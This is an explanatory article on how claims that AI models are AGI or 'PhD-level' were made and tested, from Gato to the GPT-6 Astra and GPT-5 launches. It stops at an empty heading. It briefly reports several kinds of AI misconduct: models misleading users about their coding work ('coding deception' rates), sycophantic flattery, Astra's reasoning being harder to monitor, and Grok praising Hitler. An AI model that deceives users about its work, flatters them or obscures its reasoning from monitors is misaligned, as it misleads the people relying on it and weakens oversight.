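# Claims that a new AI model is artificial general intelligence or an expert in every field: how they were received and tested

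## What does it mean to call a model AGI or expert-level?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with human-level ability across the full range of mental tasks. Researchers and companies share that rough idea but have never agreed on an exact definition or threshold. Calling a model expert-level is a narrower claim. It means the model performs like a trained specialist, often described as "PhD-level", in many fields or all of them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made both kinds of claim. It presented GPT-5 as a "PhD-level expert" in August 2025, and when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era".

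Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. He used it for systems that rival the human brain and could serve in almost any operation that otherwise needs human intelligence. Shane Legg coined it again in 2001, without knowing of Gubrud's paper, for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. Its meaning has since shifted, according to Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, partly because people now confuse how general a system is with how clever it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued on those grounds in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, still doesn't use the term for current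 systems, because he thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet first. Both sides could have their facts right and still disagree, because they mean different things by AGI.

### How a company announces a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Companies release such models in a fairly standard way, and the launch of Astra on September 3, 2026 included every usual element.

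Brockman made his remark about an AGI era at the press briefing. Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. A demonstration video showed the model formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and included tables of test scores, praise from business customers and many footnotes. According to a note under the tables, each score is the best the model reached at any effort setting, and the tested version may differ slightly from the one customers use.

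When a company releases a model, it also publishes a system card, which is the model's technical and safety document. For Astra, OpenAI added a short summary, *Safety overview* (2026), which covers the model's hacking ability, resistance to misuse and tendency to stay within its instructions. It also reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

A limited set of organisations had access to Astra on the first day, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to get it over the following days. Most people with an opinion about Astra on September 3 had therefore based it on OpenAI's own material or someone else's account of it.

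### What stands behind a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of graduate-level science questions. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer Anthropic, defines a task as a test with set inputs and a criterion for success. It calls each attempt at a task a trial, and whatever scores the result a grader.

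A harness is the software around a model that sets its tools, its memory between steps and how it manages its context (the text it has in view at one time). Anthropic points out that anyone who tests an AI agent is testing the model and harness together. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games whose rules the player has to discover, Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Burnell and colleagues compare the problem to deciding that a person has become more intelligent because someone handed them a calculator. They still prefer to test the whole system, since that is what people will use.

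To call a score "human-level", a tester needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people, such as the general public or specialists, on the same tasks. The result depends heavily on which group is chosen. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Because this excludes people who failed the level, the baseline is somewhat higher than the average person's performance. Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the AI.

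Reports often leave out details about the people a model is compared with. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, a developer should state the number of human participants, their qualifications, how it recruited them, and where their test conditions differed from the model's. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports for models that handle both images and text. Only 49 included a human baseline, and only one of those gave the participants' time limit.

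A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates models. GPQA Diamond has reached this point, with all six models in OpenAI's table for Astra scoring between 92.6% and 96.0%. Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of very hard academic questions, still leaves room for improvement. Four models score between 57.2% (Astra) and 65.0% on it when allowed to use tools.

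Contamination means that test questions or answers were in a model's training data, so a high score may partly reflect memory. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, cites researchers who rebuilt a mathematics benchmark with fresh questions and saw accuracy drop by up to 8%. Even when a benchmark is not contaminated, an agent may find the answers on the live web during the test. Easy questions probably leak more than hard ones, because specialists write the hard ones and fewer websites copy them. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) concludes that much of the useful information in an old benchmark comes from its few remaining hard questions.

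OpenAI tested for contamination. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks, but 39.0% on a version that OpenAI built from flaws of the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. Astra also kept its lead over the previous model, which scored 5.5% on the newer flaws. This is decent evidence that the improvement was real, even if the perfect score meant little.

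### Four definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Brockman and Sutskever, in *The OpenAI Mission*, used nearly the same words but wrote "automated" instead of "highly autonomous", which is a weaker condition. This definition is attractive because work can be observed, so someone could in principle check it occupation by occupation. But "most" is ambiguous, since it might mean most jobs, most hours or most pay. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, also objects to "economically valuable". She told Information Age, for *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), that what counts as valuable depends on labour markets, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and she asked why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence.

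OpenAI also uses a looser definition in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which refers to systems "generally smarter than humans". Johnson replied, "Which humans? Smarter at what?", and it is hard to see how anyone could run a test without first answering those questions. The OpenAI essay also describes the first AGI as a point along a continuum, which makes the start of an "era" difficult to date. In *Our principles*, from April 2026, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), restated the mission of making AGI benefit humanity but did not define AGI.

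ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, and to do so as efficiently as a human. Under this definition, how much experience a system needs to learn something new matters much more than what it already knows.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sets the strictest standard for AGI. In an interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he asked for all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, "and I mean all". He included the ability to produce a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art, and added physical skill. He argued that Einstein had a human brain, so what Einstein did is within the human range. A month later, he proposed an "Einstein test" and insisted that his definition had never changed (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026).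 A fair objection is that no single person meets this standard either. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires only human performance or better on "all or almost all cognitive tasks" and does not mention physical skill.

A hypothetical model, Quill, shows how much these definitions differ. Quill works unattended for weeks and does accounting, programming, contract drafting and customer support better than the people who do them now. Suppose such desk jobs account for 60% of all wages. Quill learned these skills from an enormous number of examples, and it needs 400 rounds of a new card game to play as well as a person does after ten. It has never come up with a new scientific theory, and it cannot control a robot.

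| Definition | Is Quill AGI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Yes | It outperforms people at most work, if pay is the measure; counting hours might reverse the answer |
| "Generally smarter than humans" | Unclear | It knows more than anyone and learns more slowly than almost everyone |
| ARC Prize | No | It needs 40 times as much experience as a person to learn the game |
| Hassabis | No | It lacks the highest creativity and any physical skill |

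Conversely, a system that could learn any skill as quickly as a person, but had not yet learned a trade, would meet ARC Prize's definition of AGI. It would not meet the charter's definition until it had learned a trade.

### Scores, comparisons, claims and forecasts

Headlines about a launch tend to run together four kinds of statement, and each needs different evidence.

A test score, such as 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, is the easiest claim to check because someone else can run the same test in the same harness. Comparing a model with experts requires having experts do the same tasks. In OpenAI's launch post, an executive at Harvey, a legal AI company, wrote that Astra approaches legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does". This is a customer's impression from early testing and may be accurate, but it comes without lawyers' scores for comparison. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker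 Nvidia, wrote after the launch that "AGI has arrived", but nobody can assess that claim without knowing which definition he meant. Hassabis's estimate in January 2026 that AGI was five to ten years away is a forecast, which can be checked in time if he keeps the same definition.

According to Information Age, Brockman imagined people looking back in a couple of years and asking when AGI was created, and said "I think it might be about this model". His remark is partly a claim about Astra and partly a prediction of what others will later decide, so critics and headline writers who treat it as a flat assertion slightly misread it.

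Failing a benchmark can count against a claim that a model is AGI more than passing it counts in favor. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 in its standard harness, so a clear failure there would count against a model. But the foundation had said in advance that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, and after testing Astra it called the result meaningful progress and declined to call the model AGI.

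### What "PhD-level" leaves open

The phrase "PhD-level" often starts as a description of test questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, uses it to describe the science questions in GPQA Diamond. People writing slides or headlines then apply the phrase to a model that answers those questions correctly.

A doctorate covers one field, so "PhD-level in any subject" compares a model with experts from every field, and a fair test would need a human baseline in each. Results vary a good deal even within science. Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond but 60.3% on LifeSciBench and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, two life-science benchmarks, according to its launch post. Without human scores on those two, a reader cannot tell whether 37.1% is poor or better than most biologists would manage.

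A doctorate mostly certifies the ability to do research, which is different from passing exams. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed graduate-level exam-style problems among the things that AI could do, and problems needing novel insight among those it could not. That has since changed, at least in mathematics. OpenAI reported at the launch that Astra had helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 186 apart, where the best previous bound was 240. This is research by any standard, but it is in one subject, where other people can check a proof line by line.

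Tools affect the comparison between models and people too. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a setup where the model could write and run its own code. The human participants had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so the foundation treats that result as the combined performance of a model and its tools.

The error rate is probably the most important omission. Anthropic distinguishes the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts from the chance that it succeeds every time. If an agent gets a task right 75% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, but the chance of three successes is 0.75³, or about 42%. The higher figure suits a mathematician who can check each attempted proof and discard the failures, while the lower one suits a hospital that wants every dose correct.

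A model's "time horizon" depends on a similar choice. It is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For software tasks, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best systems of the time at just over two hours with a 50% success rate and 25 minutes with an 80% success rate.

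## Which models have been announced in these terms, and by whom?

Another company's model was presented this way before OpenAI's. Between May 2022 and March 2026, a DeepMind researcher, a Microsoft research team, an economist and four chief executives made such claims. Some said that AGI had arrived or partly arrived, one said that only engineering work remained, and one said that a chatbot was better than people with doctorates in every subject. Most added a qualification that was often missing from the headlines.

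### Gato, May 2022

DeepMind's Gato could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, using one network with a single set of weights, the numbers a network learns in training. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained it on 604 tasks, mostly by having it imitate recordings of specialist programs. Gato got at least halfway from random play to the specialist's score on more than 450 of those tasks, and it matched or beat the average human in 23 Atari games. The paper calls Gato a "generalist agent" but does not claim that it is AGI, and it places such models at the "proof-of-concept stage".

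Nando de Freitas, one of the paper's senior authors, went further on Twitter. A writer at The Next Web had compared Gato to a console that stores 600 games, as opposed to one game playable in 600 ways. De Freitas replied on May 14: "My opinion: It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He listed the remaining work, including bigger and safer models, better memory and more varied data, and wrote that "solving these scaling challenges is what will deliver AGI". He was giving his opinion on how to reach AGI and did not say that Gato had reached it.

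The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of this approach, responded at once with *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, which collected mistakes by Gato and similar systems, such as an image generator that could not reliably put a red cube on top of a blue one. He also quoted Murray Shanahan, a colleague of de Freitas at DeepMind, who saw "very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone" would produce human-level generalisation. The Next Web's writer thought AGI was decades or perhaps centuries away, and pointed out that DeepMind had not described Gato as capable of general intelligence.

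The Gato paper gives the critics some support. In early tests, showing Gato a demonstration in an unfamiliar environment did not help it significantly, and picking up a new task from a demonstration is close to what it couldn't do according to the console comparison. But de Freitas was talking about Gato's successors. The researchers kept Gato to 1.2 billion parameters (weights) so that it could control a robot in real time, and the failures of such a small model are weak evidence of what a much larger one would do. Marcus was still citing de Freitas's tweet in a 2025 essay for Fortune, to show how sure some researchers had been that scale was enough.

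### *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and advertised, among other things, its result on the bar exam. About a week later Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 154-page paper on the model. Its central sentence says that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. Microsoft had already put $1 billion into OpenAI and agreed that year to invest $10 billion more, according to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*

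The team gave GPT-4 problems in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology, and mostly reported its answers as individual examples. They asked it to write a rhyming poem proving that there are infinitely many primes. They asked how to make a stable stack of a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. In the best-known example, they asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams, although the version they had worked only with text. To check that it had not just memorised a drawing, they deleted the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to put it back, which it did in the right place.

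The paper gives two reasons for preferring examples to benchmarks. OpenAI had not shared full details of the training data, so the team had to assume that GPT-4 had already seen every public benchmark, or something like it. They also thought that benchmarks mostly test one skill at a time and would not measure the ability to combine skills from distant fields. A proof in verse, for example, needs both mathematics and poetry, and few people had ever had reason to write one. The team compared their method to psychology and admitted that it was subjective and informal, and might not satisfy rigorous standards of scientific evaluation.

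As The Decoder noted at the time, the paper defines AGI as a system at the human level and presents GPT-4 as only a first step. The abilities it has in mind include reasoning, planning and learning from experience. The authors reported that GPT-4 made elementary mistakes in arithmetic, planned badly when a task required it to look ahead, and could not go on learning after its training had ended. They called it an incomplete AGI because it lacked part of what their definition required. They did not say how much planning or learning a complete AGI would need.

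The team tested an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet trained to avoid hate speech and misinformation. Metz (2023), in the New York Times article *Microsoft Says New A.I. Shows Signs of Human Reasoning*, reported that outside experts therefore could not verify the paper's claims, and that Microsoft described the public version as less powerful. A poor drawing of a unicorn by the public version therefore did not prove the paper wrong.

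That article brought the paper to a much wider audience two months after its release, as Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023) observed. It also carried the best-known criticisms, two of which OnMSFT, a news site about Microsoft, relayed. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University said big companies were using the research paper format for publicity, and called *Sparks* a prime example. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, thought GPT-4 might well be powerful but doubted that its text was evidence of human-like reasoning and understanding.

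A more basic problem with the method is that examples chosen by the experimenters cannot give a success rate. A reader who sees one good drawing of a unicorn doesn't know how many bad ones the model would produce. Some of the examples were also less novel than they looked. Euclid's proof about the primes must occur many times in any large collection of text, so GPT-4 needed to supply only the rhymes. The horn test is better evidence, because the team changed the problem after the model had answered and watched what it did next. The paper would have been stronger with more tests like that.

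Altman called GPT-4 "still flawed, still limited" on the day of its release. Kahn writes that even Altman distanced himself from the paper with these words, but the paper had not yet come out, so they are better read as his view of the model than as a reply to Microsoft.

In its defence, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" concedes most of Sap's point in its introduction, and its title claims only "sparks". The model may also have seen existing benchmarks in training, so they were not obviously a more scientific test than new questions. The paper's main observation has held up: one model could do passable work in law, medicine and programming without special training for each field. This was news in early 2023, though people now take it for granted.

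Agüera y Arcas and Norvig went further than Microsoft, declaring in a 2023 essay that AGI had already arrived. They based this on language models' ability to do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas has since told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system which masters it gains an open-ended range of other abilities. Human brains do not work like that, since people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. He replies that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning. If he is right, *Sparks* was too cautious. But this argument depends partly on considering only the range of things a system can do, while the definition in *Sparks* also requires the system to do them well.

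### o3 and Grok 4, 2025

By January 2025 OpenAI's language had become bolder. Altman wrote on his blog that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI", although around the same time he told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term". OpenAI had just announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and its test scores had drawn attention. The most quoted claim that o3 was AGI came from an economist outside the company, Tyler Cowen.

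On the day of o3's release, Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), "I think it is AGI, seriously." He invited readers to ask the model a lot of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks and said that he knew AGI when he saw it. In a qualification a day later, quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), he said that he did not mind if others refused to call o3 AGI, and he accepted that people could trick it, usually with questions that humans find simple. He still held that on a vast array of topics "it wipes the floor with the humans".

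Cowen's question deserves an answer, because many people who had once imagined AGI as a machine that could discuss any subject intelligently now had one, and some of them raised their standard without saying so. But failing easy questions is a serious problem under any definition of AGI that requires the full range of human abilities, and Cowen mentioned such failures only in passing.

Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, called Cowen's argument "half-assed". Part of his reply is about Cowen more than o3. Marcus says that Cowen rarely mentions prominent sceptics and once posted a Francis Bacon quotation that ChatGPT had made up. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, took a position between the two. In a passage reposted by the programmer Willison (2025), Mollick said he didn't know whether o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were AGI, given the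 problems with defining the term. He suggested "Jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman in some tasks and so unreliable in others that people need expertise to tell which is which. This description is more useful than a yes or no, but it also shows how adding an adjective lets people keep using the term when a model doesn't fit it.

In June 2024, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, predicted "PhD-level intelligence" (Fortune, 2025). Elon Musk claimed more than that for Grok 4, the new model from his company xAI. In a livestream on July 9, 2025, he called it "better than PhD level in every subject, no exceptions", though the full remark, quoted in PinkNews' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 in the wake of Nazi controversy* (2025), begins by limiting the claim to academic questions. Musk added that Grok 4 might at times lack common sense and had not yet invented new technologies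 or discovered new physics, but that doing so was "just a matter of time".

With those limits, the claim is about answering exam questions, and xAI presented evidence of that kind. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* reports Musk's claim that Grok 4 could get perfect scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, and near-perfect scores in every subject on the GRE, its counterpart for graduate study. Engadget reported that on Humanity's Last Exam, the ordinary version scored about 40% and Grok 4 Heavy, in which several copies of the model work together, scored over 50%. The result was impressive, because no single person could come close to 40% on questions from so many fields. But it doesn't establish "every subject, no exceptions", which would require a human baseline in each subject.

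Greenhalgh (2025), an academic replying to a report in Ars Technica, argued that a doctorate shows a commitment to producing knowledge and should not be used to measure how much someone knows. Musk partly concedes this in his qualification about new physics.

Much of the immediate reaction focused on Grok's praise of Hitler, posted on X the day before the launch, rather than on Musk's claims about the new model. Engadget noted that Musk talked for almost an hour without mentioning the posts. Willison (2025) wrote that xAI would have to do a lot better if it wanted developers to build on Grok, and pointed out that Grok 4 had arrived without a model card (much the same as a system card). Readers therefore could not compare Musk's words with a technical account from xAI on the day of the launch. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in similar terms the following month.

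### From Integral AI to Nvidia, December 2025 to March 2026

In December 2025 Integral AI, a startup based in Tokyo and Silicon Valley and led by former Google employee Jad Tarifi, announced what it called the world's first "AGI-capable model". This was a more sweeping claim than any of the large companies had made. By Integral AI's definition, such a model must teach itself new skills without prepared data or human help, do so safely and reliably, and use no more energy than a person would to learn the same skill. The company reported that robots running the model had learned new skills in real surroundings without supervision. It also described the model as still in its infancy, and "AGI-capable" is a hedge, because a model capable of becoming AGI may not be AGI yet.

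Those criteria are more definite than anything Altman or Musk offered, and an outside laboratory could in principle test all of them. At the announcement, however, the evidence was the company's own description of its trials. Reactions were few and divided. After interviewing Tarifi, Danaylov (2025), in *Did Integral AI's Jad Tarifi Just Announce AGI?*, described "a credible claim that AGI may have just arrived", but added that it might be only the foundation of AGI. RoboHorizon's *Integral AI Claims AGI Breakthrough With 'World Model'* (2025) opened by sympathising with readers who had developed "AGI fatigue".

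Altman made three remarks that winter that don't quite agree. In a December podcast interview, reported in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*, he proposed that everyone agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much so far. He said that the mistake had been never to define AGI, but OpenAI's own charter contains a definition. He suggested moving on to superintelligence, which he defined as a system that could be a better president, chief executive or head of a large laboratory than any person, even a person with AI to help.

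In a February 2026 Forbes profile, Altman said, "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it." He later told the magazine that he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Expects to Get What He Wants*. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told Forbes that he didn't think anyone was close to AGI, and that "it's not about Sam or me declaring it". Later that month in New Delhi, Altman said that AGI felt "pretty close at this point", as Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026) reported. Within about ten weeks, he had said that AGI had gone past, that it had basically been built, and that it was still to come. The kindest reading is that he thinks the boundary is too blurred for the differences to matter, but in that case readers learn very little when he uses the term.

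In March 2026, the interviewer Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang how long it would be before an AI system could do Huang's job, which Fridman defined as starting, growing and running a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Fridman called this a "ridiculous definition perhaps" and offered a range of five to twenty years. Huang replied, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI."

According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Huang pointed out that Fridman had said a billion dollars but had not said "forever". An AI agent might create a simple app that a few billion people each paid 50 cents to use, he said, and the business could fold soon afterwards. He compared this with websites of the early internet era that had been no more sophisticated. But he put the chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia at "zero percent". Huang had said yes to the easier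 question of whether an AI could have one lucky success, but his answer to Fridman's actual question, which was about doing Huang's job, was plainly no.

Kahn's report included the whole exchange and noted that few AI researchers would accept Fridman's definition, since building a business may require far less than the full range of human mental skills. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares fell 0.3% and suggested that investors might not believe Huang, though a change that small could have had any cause. Cowen had argued a year earlier that AGI's arrival would not move share prices much because investors had already allowed for rapid progress, so the small change is consistent with his view as well as Fortune's. Huang made the claim again in September, after the release of Astra.

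### What recurs, and who stayed out

Three features recur in these cases, though few cases show all three. A senior person goes further than the organisation's written documents, the claim is a personal view or describes something that has supposedly already happened, and nobody states a threshold.

| Case | Who made the claim | What the written document said | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gato, 2022 | A senior author of the paper, on Twitter | A "generalist agent" at an early stage | None |
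| GPT-4, 2023 | Microsoft researchers | The claim was in the paper itself | Human level, with no pass mark |
| o3, 2025 | An outside economist | His claim was his own, not OpenAI's | He would know it when he saw it |
| Grok 4, 2025 | The head of xAI, on a livestream | No model card at launch | "PhD level", without specialists' scores |
| Integral AI, 2025 | The company | "AGI-capable", in a press release | Three criteria, tested in-house |
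| Altman, 2025–26 | The head of OpenAI, in interviews | The charter's definition, which he did not apply | None |
| Huang, March 2026 | The head of a chip supplier, on a podcast | None | A $1 billion company, proposed by the interviewer |

Gato fits this pattern best. The paper was reviewed and reported only what the researchers had measured, while the tweet appeared under one man's name and did not commit anyone else to the claim. *Sparks* breaks the first habit because it made the bold claim in the paper itself, with 154 pages of material that readers could argue with. That is probably why it drew more detailed criticism than the rest, and the researchers deserve credit for it. Integral AI broke the third habit by publishing criteria.

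A claim framed as a personal belief is hard to hold against a company, and a claim that AGI has already gone by leaves no moment when anyone could have checked. The phrasing may also be innocent, because if there is no agreed definition, someone who honestly thinks AGI has arrived can offer only an opinion, and "I think" is the right way to begin. Cowen, who had no model of his own to promote, spoke in much the same way as Altman and Huang. Speakers could still name the definition they are using and say which result would change their minds. Integral AI at least named its criteria, but none of the other speakers came close to doing both.

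Several people with as much reason to make such claims did not. DeepMind published Gato without saying it might be AGI, and Shanahan publicly disagreed with his own colleague. Nadella rejected Altman's statement even though Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in a 2024 essay that he dislikes the term AGI, and used "powerful AI" instead. Legg was among the researchers behind *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Google DeepMind published days before Huang's interview came out. Kahn reports that the researchers would expect a system to match the median person in all ten of the mental faculties they list, and that they found current models well ahead of most people in some and far behind in others.

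## Why do models look better at launch than in ordinary use?

At a launch, a company shows tests and demonstrations that it chose and ran itself. A few hours later, the public starts using the model. People ask vague questions, try tasks that nobody at the company thought to try, and keep the servers busy, so some disappointment is normal even after an honest launch. The disappointment came unusually fast with GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025. Altman presented the model as an expert in any subject that day, and the next day he explained why it had seemed stupid.

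### The launch of GPT-5

In a briefing before the launch, Altman said that GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high school student and GPT-4 like talking to a college student, while GPT-5 was the first model that felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert", according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. On the livestream he said it was like talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, any area you need, on demand", according to PBS's *OpenAI releases hotly anticipated GPT-5 update*. Both remarks describe how a conversation feels, which is a weaker claim than saying that the model can do an expert's work. The headline of *GPT-5*, Keegan's (2025) report for Sherwood News, left out the word "like" and added that the model "sucks at spelling and geography".

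Altman did not claim that GPT-5 was AGI. According to Platformer's *GPT-5 is alive*, he told reporters that the model could not keep learning from what it came across after release, and that he thought AGI should be able to. But Quartz quotes him calling it "clearly a model that is generally intelligent". These statements are consistent only if "generally intelligent" is a lower standard than AGI, and few listeners would have made that distinction.

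OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), advertised "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands". It reported scores of 94.6% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong high school students, and 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix real faults in open-source software. The evidence closest to Altman's claim came from an internal benchmark of professional tasks in more than 40 occupations, including law, logistics, sales and engineering. With its reasoning mode on, GPT-5 matched or beat experts in roughly half the cases, which is impressive for a general-purpose model, but the experts did better in the rest.

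Some of the charts on the livestream were wrong. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) points out that one chart had bars of equal height for 69.1% and 30.8%, and a taller bar for 52.8%. The 52.8% was GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified without reasoning, and the 69.1% belonged to the older model o3. Anyone who looked only at the bars would have thought that GPT-5 beat o3 even without reasoning, when it scored 16 points lower.

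Another chart covered "coding deception", roughly how often a model misleads the user about its work on a coding task. It labelled GPT-5's rate as 50.0% but gave it a shorter bar than o3, whose rate was 47.4%. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that OpenAI later corrected GPT-5's figure to 16.5%, which matches the bar. OpenAI also apologised for the "chart crime". The original label made GPT-5 look about three times worse than it was, so carelessness is a better explanation than deceit.

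### What users found in the first days

Users found that GPT-5 failed some questions a child could answer. When the sociologist Kieran Healy asked how many times the letter b appears in "blueberry", GPT-5 kept answering three. Another user asked which US states have an R in their names and got a list that included Indiana, Illinois and Texas. Keegan, who collected both examples, noted that Google's Gemini had failed in similar ways. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5 also gave the wrong answer to 5.9 = x + 5.11, where x is 0.79.

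A reporter at The Register asked GPT-5 for a map of the United States with every state named. It labeled Oregon "Onegon", Oklahoma "Gelahbrin" and Minnesota "Ternia", and got only Montana and Kansas right. In Language Log's *Chain of thought hallucination?* (2025), a linguist repeated the request and got a somewhat better map, though it labeled Florida "FEORDA". When the linguist asked for a written list of the states with their capitals and areas, GPT-5 made no mistakes.

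These errors do not all have the same cause. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5*, explains that the new models produced only text and that OpenAI left image generation to separate models. The misspelled maps are therefore poor evidence about GPT-5's knowledge of geography, but good evidence about ChatGPT, the product customers were paying for. Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (August 2026) found that AI systems still labelled pictures badly, even when the pictures themselves were impressive.

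Counting letters is hard for a language model because it receives text in chunks called tokens, which are usually longer than one letter. This helps explain the blueberry mistake, but the mistake was avoidable, since most rival models of the time could answer the question correctly. The algebra mistake is harder to explain in a model that scored so high in competition mathematics, though it makes more sense given which version of GPT-5 was probably answering.

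### The router and the return of GPT-4o

In ChatGPT, GPT-5 was several models under one name. A fast model answered most questions, a slower reasoning model handled harder ones, and software called a router chose between them. According to OpenAI, the router considered the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". People who reached their usage limit got a smaller "mini" version.

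There was a good reason for this design, which let millions of people use a reasoning model for the first time without having to know that it existed. But two people could put the same question to "GPT-5" and get answers from models of very different strength, with no indication on the screen that this had happened.

GPT-5's router failed on launch day. Altman wrote the next day that the "autoswitcher" had been out of action "for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. In the same post, reproduced by Willison (2025), he promised to change how the router made its decisions, show people which model was answering, and make reasoning easier to switch on manually.

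The breakdown explains only some of the bad answers. If the router needed new decision rules as well as a repair, it had probably been sending too many questions to the fast model even when it worked. Dan Shipper of the newsletter company Every, who tried GPT-5 before its public release, found that it sometimes made things up when he showed it a photograph of a page from a novel, but answered accurately when he told it to think longer. The non-reasoning chat model also kept making the blueberry mistake when people bypassed the router and asked it the question hundreds of times.

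OpenAI had made things worse by withdrawing its older models at the same time. Accounts lost GPT-4o, o3 and several others as soon as they received GPT-5, and old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Willison noted that there was no notice period. Some people lost a tool their work depended on, and others felt they had lost a companion. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Another user wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

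By Friday evening GPT-4o was back for paying subscribers. Altman doubled the GPT-5 limits for Plus subscribers, and OpenAI began testing a cap of 3,000 reasoning requests a week. He called the sudden withdrawal of GPT-4o a mistake. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, he admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of its traits, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways.

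He may well have been right about the performance. People can miss GPT-4o's warmth even if GPT-5 is no worse at law or mathematics, so the anger over GPT-4o is poor evidence about GPT-5's ability. Some of GPT-5's coldness was probably deliberate. OpenAI had trained it to flatter people less, which cut sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6% in tests designed to provoke them, and the company's launch post acknowledged that such a change can make users less satisfied.

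### The people who liked it

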